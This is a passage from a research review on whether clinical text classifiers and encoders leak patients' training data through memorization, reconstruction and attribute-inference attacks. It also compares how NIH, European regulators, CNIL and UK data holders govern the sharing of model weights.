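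One task was to sort synthetic financial documents into 52 types. Another was to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, with names masked in the plans. Personal details therefore appeared only in the inputs. After training, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a detail and checked whether it wrote the detail.

For the financial documents, training raised the share of recovered details from 10.0% to 11.3%. The share was probably high before training because the synthetic documents repeat stock values such as "John Doe". For the discharge summaries, the model produced one correct name before training and one after. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the number of correct names rose from 25 to 91, but these included 15 different names both times. Four other training runs gave counts between 29 and 36.

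Training made the model assign much higher probabilities to the names in the summaries. The model may have memorized names that it rarely outputs, or it may have learned what German hospital letters look like. Szep and colleagues don't say whether the training loss covered the input tokens as well as the answers. If it did, the model was trained to predict the names token by token, which never happens with a BERT classifier.

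Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, penalized errors only on the answers. They trained a 20-billion-parameter decoder to identify what bank customers wanted, and planted 64 messages that each had an invented customer name and a four-digit code. The answer had to include the code. In one version the message showed the code, and in the other it was blacked out. The researchers then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them:

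exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

The maximum exposure is 13.29, and a true code in the middle of the ranking scores 1. When the code had been visible in training, the median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 copies, which is close to guessing. When the code had been hidden, the median reached the maximum by 16 copies. The model could copy a visible code, so it had little need to memorize it.

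This fits the Reddit result if models mainly memorize information that they need for the right answer but can't work out from the input. Nothing in ten random words suggests a forum, so the model had to memorize the link. In the Antwerp model's task, the surrounding words usually make it clear that "Peeters" is a name. By this reasoning, the notes most at risk are those whose label doesn't follow from the text, such as a note with the wrong code or one that barely mentions the diagnosis. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a guarantee of privacy, since they tested only invented codes and a limited set of queries.

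### Small training sets and well-informed attackers

Most research on reconstructing training data from classifiers has used images. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten attacks on image classifiers, and none reproduced a training set exactly. The table shows results for two of the attacks on a classifier trained on photographs of faces. Memorization is how much less likely the model would be to classify a photograph correctly if it had not trained on that photograph. Coverage is the share of training photographs that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction.

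| Training photographs | Memorization | Coverage, weights only | Coverage, weights and similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 31% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 10% | 32% |

The attack that uses only the weights starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until the classifier assigns it to a person with high confidence. The result can look like random noise even when the confidence is above 0.9, so a confident label is poor evidence that an attack has found a training example. The other attack trains an image generator on similar photographs so that the results look like faces. Attackers who could only query the model also needed similar images. Wen and colleagues also mention promising results from an attack that reconstructs one missing record, but the attacker already has the rest of the training set.

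The perfect coverage at 1,000 photographs may be a result of how coverage is measured. Each reconstruction is compared only with photographs that have the same label, and each person appears to have had one photograph at that size and about twenty at the largest. With one photograph per person, any reconstruction matches it by default. Memorization would also be complete, since a model can't recognize someone whose only photograph was left out of training. As the number of photographs per person grows, the attacks capture what those photographs have in common and recover fewer individual images.

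For a text classifier, the number of training records per label may therefore matter as much as the total. The Antwerp model has few labels and many examples of most of them, so an attack that reconstructs inputs from the label "patient's name" would tend to recover a typical name. A model that assigns rare diagnosis codes may have learned one of them from two or three patients, so any text that an attack on that code recovers would come from their notes.

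## Can a model reveal a fact about a person without reproducing any text?

An attacker can use attribute inference to work out one missing fact about Maria Peeters, such as her diagnosis, without the wording of her note. This can work even if the model returns only a single number.

### From a dose back to a gene

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, 2014) studied warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. Researchers publish formulas that predict the dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the patient's variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The team fitted a linear regression of this kind to data from 2,644 patients, then used it in reverse to infer a patient's gene variants from their dose. Their attacker knows the patient's demographic details and actual dose, how common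 each genotype is, and the formula's typical error, which developers often publish.

1. List every combination of attributes that fits the known facts, including each possible genotype.
2. Use the formula to predict a dose for each combination.
3. Give more weight to combinations whose attributes are common and whose predicted dose is close to the real one.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

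Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, about 5 percentage points less than a model trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common genotype is right for 75% of patients, and the attack was no more accurate.

Most of the 22-point gain on VKORC1 did not depend on whether a patient was in the training data, since the attack was only 3 points more accurate on training patients than on others. The formula reflects the biological fact that people with different variants need different doses, so it helps an attacker infer the variant of anyone whose dose they know. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), which reviews the baselines researchers have used, gives the same contrast, with an improvement of 22% over the general frequency of the attribute but only 3% when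 the baseline is people held out of training.

The small gap was probably real, since it persisted across 100 other splits of the patients. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 or less removed it. But in simulated trials, formulas with an epsilon of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other harms to as much as 1.26 times that of fixed dosing.

### Members against non-members

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, formalized the comparison between patients in the training data and others. The attacker receives the model and a partial record, drawn either from the training data or from the wider population it came from, and guesses the missing attribute.

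attribute advantage = P(right guess | member) − P(right guess | non-member)

Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with the best possible guesser who has no model. They preferred their own definition because the alternative would make a more accurate model seem to leak more, even if it had learned only general patterns. Under their definition, an attacker can inflate the score by deliberately guessing wrong about people who seem to be non-members. Yeom and colleagues accept this because anyone who can do it can already tell who was in the training data. Any attribute attack with an advantage also works as a membership attack of the same strength. The attacker runs it on someone whose attribute they already know and calls that person a member if the guess is right.

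The advantage also depends on how strongly the model's output responds to the attribute. Yeom and colleagues analyzed a regression model with normally distributed errors and an attribute with two equally common values. The attacker is then right with probability

Φ(τ / 2σ)

where τ is how much the output changes when the attribute changes, σ is the model's typical error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the table, σ is 1 for members and 2 for non-members, as it might be for an overfitted model.

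| Change in output, τ | Right about members | Right about non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

In the last row, the attacker learns almost everyone's attribute, yet the advantage is close to zero. A small advantage means that people would have gained little by keeping their records out of the training data, but the model may still expose a lot about them.

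### Reading a success rate

Suppose an attacker uses a hospital's model to guess whether patients have a certain condition. The guesses are right for 62% of patients in the training data and 58% of patients outside it. A simple statistical model built only from public data is right 57% of the time.

| Comparison | Difference | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 57% correct | What anyone could guess |
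| Non-members, compared with the simple model | 1 point | General patterns that the hospital's model learned |
| Members, compared with non-members | 4 points | Training on the person's own record |

Training on a person's record therefore accounts for only 4 points of the members' 62%. Subtracting the simple model's 57% would give 5 points, but one of those comes from general medical knowledge that the attacker could also apply to someone whose record was not used in training.

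Detecting a gap this small requires a large test. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone could easily produce it, and reducing the margin of error to 4 points takes about 1,150 patients per group. An average can also hide near-certain guesses about a few patients.

### Is it only imputation?

Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled in a record's missing fields from its other fields, a method called imputation that they have not traditionally treated as a privacy problem. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attribute inference does more than imputation. In three of their four tests, three of the four attacks, including two from earlier papers, were less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

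They then gave the attacker the more realistic goal of picking out people with a sensitive attribute as confidently as possible. They trained a small classifier on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients, who made up 28% of the records. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident choices were right for different numbers of complete records the attacker already had from the same population.

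| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's output probabilities | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The model added almost nothing for an attacker who had 5,000 records. With 50 records, an attacker who also had the model's weights did about twice as well as one without the model, so the model in effect makes up for data the attacker lacks. The attack that uses the weights finds the ten internal units whose activity best tracks the attribute in the attacker's own records, then reads those units for the target.

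A second experiment, on census records, showed larger gains from using the weights, but some of that gain probably comes from a poor baseline. The baseline, imputation, was right 55% of the time with 50 records but only 25% with 500, and more data shouldn't make a sound method worse.

To test whether the weights revealed individual records, Jayaraman and Evans removed about 39 Hispanic patients whom the weights exposed but imputation did not, then retrained the model. About 23 of them remained exposed, and about 11 other patients became newly exposed. They concluded that the model had learned about Hispanic patients in general. That is probably right for most of the removed patients, but about 15 of them were no longer exposed. Retraining the model without removing anyone would show whether this was ordinary variation between training runs.

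Differential privacy didn't stop the attack. With an epsilon of 1, the weights-only attack was right for 49% of its top choices among training patients and 48% among others, so being in the training data made almost no difference. But with 50 known records, it was still about 22 points better than imputation. Differential privacy limits what one person's record adds, but this attack mostly relied on what many records had in common.

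### Should a good guess count as a leak?

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by experts on differential privacy and cryptography to a paper about the US census, gives one answer in its title. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the problem with treating statistical inference as a violation. If a privacy test compares what an attacker knows before and after a release, publishing that smoking causes cancer counts as a violation against every smoker.

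*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) replies that the imputation baseline can be unrealistically strong. On census data, imputation beat attacks on the model only when the attacker's own data had nearly the same frequencies as the training data. With less suitable data, attacking the model worked better, especially on the most vulnerable groups. The paper therefore counts an improvement over practical imputation as leakage, even if ideal imputation would do as well. This is a fair way to judge what a release adds to an attacker's knowledge, but it doesn't show that any person's record made the difference, which requires a comparison with non-members.

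Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position. Releasing the model adds no risk if the population's statistics are already public, but often they aren't. They also point out that a harmed person has no reason to care where the inference came from. The source does matter for the remedy, however. Withholding her record protects Maria only if the leak comes from that record. If it comes from patterns among patients like her, the hospital has to restrict the model or what it discloses.

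Newer tests include controls. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses synthetic data and compares its attack with a baseline learned from a separate dataset. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) trains a second model with identical settings on different data and tries the same inference on both. If the inference works well only on the model trained on the sensitive records, memorization is the likely reason.

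### A diagnosis from an appointment reminder

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, published in June 2026, applies a member and non-member comparison to real patients. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter decoder, for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small US family practices. The notes still contained names. Every patient had a record of at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or events: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

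For each patient, the researchers gave the model information an attacker might know and had it write a clinical note. They removed from the prompt any medicines that would give away the diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the note attributed the diagnosis to the patient, directly or through symptoms and medicines.

The test used 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half had notes in the training data and half didn't, and about half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. The table averages the results over the six diagnoses.

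| What the attacker knows | AUC, training patients | Gain over other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, name and list of medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

Subtracting the gain in the last row leaves an AUC of about 0.52 for patients outside the training data, so nearly all of the above-chance performance came from training. The gain was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. An attacker could get the details used in that row from an appointment reminder. Adding the reason for the visit and the opening narrative of the latest note didn't help further, with average AUCs of about 0.72 and 0.71.

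These AUCs are hard to interpret because they cover only outputs that mention the diagnosis. For HIV, the outputs for 62 of 200 training patients did. The published figures imply that the model correctly attributed HIV to about 31 of the 91 training patients who had it, and to none of the 109 who didn't. For abortion, it was right about roughly 58 of 101 patients and made one false claim. The model therefore exposed some patients with near certainty but revealed nothing reliable about others, a difference that an average doesn't show.

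The absence of false claims in the test is weak evidence that an attacker's claims would be reliable across the full training population. Only 0.9% of the training patients had HIV, compared with nearly half of the test group. A test with 109 HIV-negative patients can't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, and at that rate fewer than one in four claims that a training patient has HIV would be correct.

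Some of the gain may also have causes other than memorization. The HIV-positive patients inside and outside the training data were poorly matched on sex. The researchers didn't match patients by doctor or practice, although the prompt named both. If a doctor treats many patients with HIV, the model could learn that connection without memorizing any one patient. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because nearly all the outputs at this level copied text from the patient's own notes. That copying also means the test doesn't isolate facts revealed without reproducing text.

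The judging seems sound after correction. A human check found 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts wrong, mostly those based on symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed all 1,084 model outputs with such verdicts and reversed 890. A bigger question is how far the results depend on overfitting. The model's error on new notes was lowest after the first pass through the training data and then rose, while its error on training notes kept falling. The leakage figures come from the model after its third pass, so stopping after the first might have exposed fewer patients.

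A decoder can also reveal much less. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested one trained on health records. More context helped it reconstruct a patient's history, but about equally for training and held-out patients. Prompts unique to one patient produced no excess disclosure of depression, which was also the hardest diagnosis to recover in the June evaluation. The researchers then added random labels to patients' records that could not be predicted from medical knowledge. The model retained these labels weakly, with an effect detectable only across the group.

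### Does the model have to write?

An attacker needs only a score that differs between candidate answers, which even models that can't write provide. A masked model gives a probability for each disease that might fill the blank in "Maria Peeters has ____", and a classifier gives a probability for the known label with each disease inserted. The attacker has to correct for how common each disease is, since a list of common conditions did better than clinical BERT in tests by Lehman and colleagues. Some attacks target the person whose details someone submits to the model, rather than someone in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests one that needs only the model's labels, and Zhang and colleagues used another to infer race from the vectors of face photographs.

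Scoring can have an advantage over generating text. The June evaluation produced one note per patient, and most never mentioned HIV, whereas scoring "HIV" directly would give a result for every patient. Generating text is more useful when the attacker doesn't know what to look for, since a decoder can produce a diagnosis that nobody thought to test.

The failed attacks on clinical BERT can't be compared directly with the June results, because those attacks didn't use the appointment details that produced the large gain. The models also differ in how much text they can process at once. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, while the notes in the June evaluation averaged about 2,645 tokens and opened with the visit details. An encoder with a 512-token limit, trained on such notes, would often get a patient's date of birth and diagnosis in separate pieces, with little chance to link them. The decoder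 was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, and some newer encoders, such as ModernBERT, can take inputs that long.

The June evaluation included no encoder, so it can't show how much these differences matter. A fair comparison would train an encoder and a decoder of similar size on the same notes, with the same amount of context, and give the attacker the same appointment details for both. The difference between the attacker's results for members and non-members would then measure how much each model reveals because of a patient's own record, whether or not it can generate text.

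## What do data holders and regulators require before weights are shared?

Organizations that control health data disagree about whether permission to share a model's weights should depend on whether the model is generative. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and runs repositories of human genomes, bases its rule on that distinction.

### The NIH pause on generative models

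Researchers who use genomes from NIH's controlled-access repositories agree not to pass the data or "Data Derivatives" to anyone NIH has not approved. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice NIH issued on 28 March 2025, classed generative AI models developed from this data, including their parameters, as derivatives. Researchers may still train such a model if NIH has approved the use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. Researchers whose projects are expiring can ask for a renewal to keep using their models.

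The NIH notice does not define "generative" or mention encoders or classifiers. A classifier that predicts a disease from someone's genetic variants is not generative in any usual sense, so it probably falls outside the new category. It may still not be shareable, because the older ban on passing on derivatives applies and the notice does not specify whether a classifier's weights count as derivatives under the general terms of the agreement.

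It is less clear whether encoders are exempt. Suppose a laboratory trains a BERT-like model on DNA by hiding some of the letters and having the model restore them. If "generative" refers to the developer's purpose, the model is exempt, because the laboratory built it to produce vectors. If the word refers to what someone could do with the weights, the model is probably not exempt, since anyone can generate sequences by having it fill in masked letters or by training it further. An embedding model built from a decoder raises the same question, because it may contain a complete text generator. A researcher would have to ask NIH which reading applies.

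NIH's concern that a shared model might disclose its training data applies to more than models that generate text. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH called the ban a temporary pause and asked how developers could prevent memorization and leakage. Its example of a leak was membership inference, which also works on models that output a single number. But three of the five studies it listed as background are about large language models, including the one in which Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. This may explain why NIH limited the ban to generative models.

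The request closed on 16 July 2025. The page for NIH's *Comment Form*, last updated in June 2026, shows only that the request has closed. NIH appears not to have issued the guidance it promised, so the temporary pause is now in its 21st month.

A broader NIH proposal from December 2025 would require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including genomes, personal health data and head scans, unless participants have explicitly consented to open sharing or the law provides for it (NIH, 2025). A project that collected hospital notes with NIH money would have to protect the notes, but the draft doesn't mention AI models, so it's unclear whether a BERT model trained on the notes would need the same protection.

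One part of the draft does concern a system that works much like a masked model. Genetic tests often read only some positions in a person's genome, and an imputation server fills in the rest by comparing them with a panel of fuller genomes. NIH now allows controlled-access data to be used this way only in limited cases. It asked whether approved users should be able to run their own servers if they protect the panel against known attacks, meet NIH security standards, and a federal agency funds or operates the server. The panel would stay on the server while outsiders used the predictions. Under the March notice, developers of generative models have no comparable way to offer a service without releasing the weights.

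Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) urged NIH to stop assigning controls by data type alone and to consider the risk in context, including what other data someone could link to a record. In its summary, AMIA (2026) also asked the agency to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, though neither request would necessarily allow weights to leave those environments.

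### The European test

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information, so whether it applies to a model depends on whether the model is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the law applied consistently across countries, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

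The Board answered no in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model's weights usually contain no records that someone could look up, but the Board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in them. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could

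- extract personal data about them directly from the model, or
- obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have the model. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes, other information an attacker could get, and the technology available and how it is developing.

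Under this test, it is hard to argue that a model is safe because it cannot generate text. The Board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, so a hospital can't rely on its classifier returning only labels. The Board says an attacker might achieve membership inference in realistic scenarios, and it also counts inaccurate personal data inferred statistically. The test covers every individual, so a low average rate of leakage isn't enough.

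The reference-model attack on clinical BERT would probably count against a claim that a model trained on an HIV clinic's notes is anonymous. However, the attacker needs text that closely matches the patient's record, and a regulator would have to judge how likely an attacker is to have it. That likelihood could differ between a model anyone can download and one only a few employees can use, and the Board says regulators may expect different levels of testing in the two cases.

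The developer has to provide the evidence, and regulators review its documentation. This might describe how the developer limited the personal data in the training set, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested the model against current attacks. The Board expects regulators to decide case by case and to assume that a thorough evaluation is usually necessary.

A model that fails the test can still be shared lawfully, but the GDPR then applies to the release and to everyone who uses the model. An organization that deploys someone else's model should also check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build it.

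### What counts as evidence in France

The French regulator, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Whoever trains a model on personal data has to analyse and document its status. The first step is to look for signs that the model may have memorized people's data. CNIL lists nine:

- identifying details, such as names, faces or exact dates of birth
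- rare or unusual records
- duplicated records
- many parameters for the amount of training data
- overfitting
- no formal privacy guarantee in training, such as differential privacy
- fine-tuning on personal data
- a function that reproduces data like the training data, such as text generation
- published attacks that succeeded on the same type of model in a similar setting

Text generation is therefore one of nine signs, and most of the others concern the data and the training. A model with none of these signs may still be unsafe, and a single sign can be enough to require attack tests.

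Two of CNIL's three short examples are models that don't generate anything. One predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so an attacker might use the scores to work out whether one of those patients has cancer. CNIL considers those rare records sufficient reason to test. The other is a network that recognizes household appliances from electricity use. Its confidence scores may be noticeably higher for homes in its training data, and this could reveal which households took part.

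By these criteria, the Antwerp model would almost certainly need testing. The team trained it repeatedly on notes that contained patients' names, and researchers have published successful membership attacks on similar encoders. The model returns only labels, which would remove one of the nine signs.

The tests include membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction, as well as regurgitation tests for generative models. CNIL advises starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones, and warns that resistance to one technique doesn't establish resistance to another. In its example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports with direct identifiers replaced. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume the reports are easy to extract too, or it can try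 harder attacks, which may give it a more accurate estimate of the risk to patients and the safeguards it needs.

A developer whose model isn't anonymous can also put it inside a service, provided they don't want to publish the weights. Use of the service may fall outside the GDPR if users cannot get at the weights and the operator restricts access, alters risky outputs and monitors for attacks. CNIL requires attack tests of the service in every such case, and it treats contracts and access limits as additions to technical protection, not replacements.

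Developers also have to recheck their analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or remove the model, but the regulator cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

Neither regulator gives a number for "insignificant", which leaves developers unsure when they have tested enough. CNIL is working with other French bodies on an auditing tool, which it announced in *PANAME* (2025). It also planned to clarify in 2026 how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

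### What holders of health data allow

MIMIC, the hospital database behind most of the clinical BERT studies, is available to approved users through PhysioNet. Some developers of models trained on MIMIC, including Lehman and colleagues, restrict their weights in the same way, while others have published theirs. There is a strong reason for the restriction: a user who can already read the notes learns little more about the patients from a model trained on them, whether or not the model can generate text. NIH uses the same reasoning to let approved users share generative models with each other.

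UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on more than 500,000 volunteers, has a rule based on what a model can give back. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers must return the parameters of a trained model to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other researchers. They may also share the model with third parties, unless it could do any of three things:

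- retrieve all or part of the data on actual participants
- generate equivalent data on individuals, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its users something comparable to working with the participants' data

UK Biobank lets researchers decide whether their own model meets its requirements. It doesn't specify an attack to test or a threshold to meet, so a team could reasonably conclude that a classifier passes because it returns only labels, without trying to reconstruct data from its weights. A model that reveals only who took part could also pass. This would matter most if everyone in the training data had the same disease, because knowing that someone took part would then reveal their diagnosis.

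The rule can also block a model that leaks nothing. A generator that produces only invented people fails the second condition, because its output could stand in for the data. UK Biobank wants to keep researchers from getting an equivalent of its data without applying for access, which is a different aim from protecting participants' privacy. It accordingly defines generative AI by purpose, covering models "designed to generate data similar to what the model was trained upon", whereas NIH does not define the term.

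For now, platform security may matter more than that policy. BioNews (2026) reports that in April 2026 UK Biobank found someone offering de-identified participant data for sale on Chinese e-commerce sites. The data had come from its online analysis platform, so UK Biobank paused all access and plans to reopen in stages. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that they would not be able to download any results at first. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The reopening was still in progress in December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertised a session on what researchers can take off the platform. A classifier that satisfies the AI policy must therefore still pass the output checks.

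Two other UK data holders, UK LLC and Genomics England, do not let trained models leave the secure environments where researchers work with their data. Staff check all exports. UK LLC, which gives access to data from long-running population studies, bans the export of any AI model "under any circumstances", whatever its type or intended use. The ban is meant to prevent breaches of participants' data embedded in the weights. Researchers can bring in outside models and share code with others in the environment. Genomics England also bars export in its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, and it refuses projects that aim to train a model and take it away. Researchers there can train models for use inside the environment and export test statistics and suitable outputs. Both organizations say their rules are under review.

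These bans are stricter than the national advice to medical researchers. In interim guidance, the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC, 2024) did not rule out sharing, but it asked researchers to consider that attackers might identify people from models fine-tuned on health data, and to work with their local data security teams. Two UK projects, GRAIMATTER and SACRO, have worked on an alternative to a ban, in which staff check a trained model before it leaves a secure environment.

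### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | What it means for an encoder or classifier |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, March 2025 notice | Model type, for one source of data | Not mentioned, though the older ban on sharing derivatives still applies |
| NIH, December 2025 draft | Type of source data | No rule for models of any kind |
| EDPB and CNIL | Likelihood of leakage, with evidence from the developer | Same test as for any other model |
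| UK Biobank | What the model can return, as the researcher judges it | Can be shared if it cannot return or imitate participants' data |
| UK LLC and Genomics England | Source data | Cannot leave |
| Common practice for MIMIC models on PhysioNet | Source data | Approved users only, with some public exceptions |

### The case for each approach

A rule based on model type is easy to apply because nobody has to run an attack. It also has some empirical support, since nearly all the long passages that researchers have extracted word for word came from models that generate text. NIH needed a rule quickly, and a temporary ban on the models with the best-documented leaks was a defensible start.

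Whether a model is generative is a poor guide to how much training data it leaks. Luo and colleagues tested a matched decoder and diffusion model, both generative, and the decoder leaked far more. An encoder trained on a hospital's notes for many passes may also expose more than a decoder trained once on a far larger collection. A rule that exempts encoders would also give laboratories a reason to describe their models as encoders, which they could do with any decoder that returns vectors.

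Leakage tests address the danger directly, because a small classifier and a large decoder are each judged by what they leak. The tests can run with little computing power, as the reference-model attack on clinical BERT did on one graphics card. But a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, as Nasr and colleagues found with ChatGPT. The strongest membership attacks need many reference models, and few hospitals have staff who could train them.

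If an attack fails on all n patients in a random sample, the hospital can be 95% confident only that it would succeed on fewer than about 3/n of the rest. With a sample of 300 patients, that limit is 1%, so in a training set of 30,000, about 300 patients could still be exposed. That risk doesn't seem insignificant for any of them. The hospital has all the records, so it can avoid this problem by testing every training patient, but someone could still invent a stronger attack later.

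The main advantage of a ban based on the source data is that it doesn't depend on predicting future attacks. Participants can also understand it easily, which matters after the UK Biobank incident. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees UK health research, stressed that public trust depends on strong governance and swift action.

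A total ban on taking models out of the research environment hinders research and the care of patients elsewhere. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to take models out to train them further, validate them on other data or use them in clinics. A model that has never left its environment is hard for others to check, and researchers may not discover that it fails on patients from another region. Bringing outside models in solves part of this problem, but no clinic can run its software from inside a research environment. A total ban also covers models trained on thousands of similar records with strong protections, even though such a model may reveal less about any one person than a published table of results.

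"AI model" is hard to define here too. Epidemiologists routinely publish the coefficients of regression models, which few people would call AI. Yet Fredrikson and colleagues used a warfarin dosing formula to infer patients' genotypes, though mostly from general biology. A ban on sharing "AI models" could block a harmless classifier while allowing a formula like the warfarin one to appear in a journal article.

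Sharing weights only with approved users preserves more of the research value, but it depends on those users keeping their agreements. UK Biobank (2026) reports that the UK Biobank data that appeared for sale had left its platform in breach of a contract with the researchers and their institutions. That leak involved records, and stolen weights would normally reveal less. But people may guard a model less carefully than a file of patient records, especially if they believe the model cannot reveal anything.

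Keeping weights private can sometimes harm privacy. The public version of the Antwerp hospital's model, trained on synthetic notes, missed about three and a half times as much identifying text as the withheld version. The test notes came from Antwerp, so the private model had an advantage that might shrink at another hospital. If much of the difference remained, hospitals limited to the public version would leave more names in the notes they pass to researchers.

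## What release policy does the evidence support?

Hospitals and other data holders can share non-generative models freely, apply the same restrictions to every model trained on private records, or test each model and decide whether to release it based on how much training data it leaks.

### The case for each policy

Developers have freely shared encoders trained on hospital notes since 2019, and nobody appears to have recovered a long passage of a patient's note from one. Most of these encoders were trained on MIMIC notes, though, and MIMIC's curators had removed the names. The record is therefore much stronger evidence for sharing encoders trained on de-identified notes than for sharing those trained on raw notes. The benefit to other hospitals also varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one model trained on a standard set of notes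 found 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary-based software found 97%.

The argument for treating all models alike is that anyone who downloads the weights can add an output layer or train the model to write. The reference-model attack on clinical BERT also needed no generated text. A uniform rule is easy to apply, too. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking each model for leaks "very much a specialist activity", so a hospital without specialists may prefer a uniform rule. The drawback is that a classifier with two labels gets the same treatment as a decoder that copies out patients' notes.

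Deciding releases by measured leakage can separate models that a rule based on model type would treat identically, such as two decoders trained on patient records. The 9-billion-parameter model in the June 2026 evaluation copied training text in nearly every output once the attacker had a patient's appointment details. The decoder in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* had 49.5 million parameters and trained on coded records from 228,508 patients, and the attacks on it revealed almost nothing about individuals. However, testing covers only the attacks someone thought to try.

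The evidence supports starting with the uniform rule, which places a model under the same restrictions as the notes it trained on. The hospital can loosen those restrictions if it removed identifying information before training and well-designed tests find little that is specific to the training patients. Whether the model can write text helps determine which tests to run, but it isn't enough to decide the release.

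### What de-identification misses

Removing names before training is the most useful protection, but it is difficult to remove them all. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built systems found 76% and 80% of them, though one was tested without the list of each patient's details that it normally searches for. The language model with the best overall score found 96%.

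The language models removed 414 identifiers that the human annotators had not marked, mostly local ones such as the hospital's abbreviation. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real. A score measured against human annotation can therefore be too high.

Even a small error rate leaves many identifiers in a large archive. The Texas notes had about 53 identifiers each, so software that found 96% of them would miss about 2 million in a million similar notes. Most would be dates, which made up 72% of the marked identifiers, but some would be names. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* points out that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups. The remaining names may therefore be spread unevenly across groups.

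Someone can also recognize a patient from details that de-identification software isn't designed to detect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, criticize the US Safe Harbor rule, which lists the identifiers to remove, because it doesn't account for how strongly the remaining details can correlate with a person's identity. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses. News reports were still enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each. Rewriting such details before training may help. In *DP-IPI* (2026), rewriting only the indirect identifiers in admission notes left them about as useful for clinical prediction as the ordinary de-identified versions, while rewriting the whole text made them less useful.

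### Duplicates and masking rules

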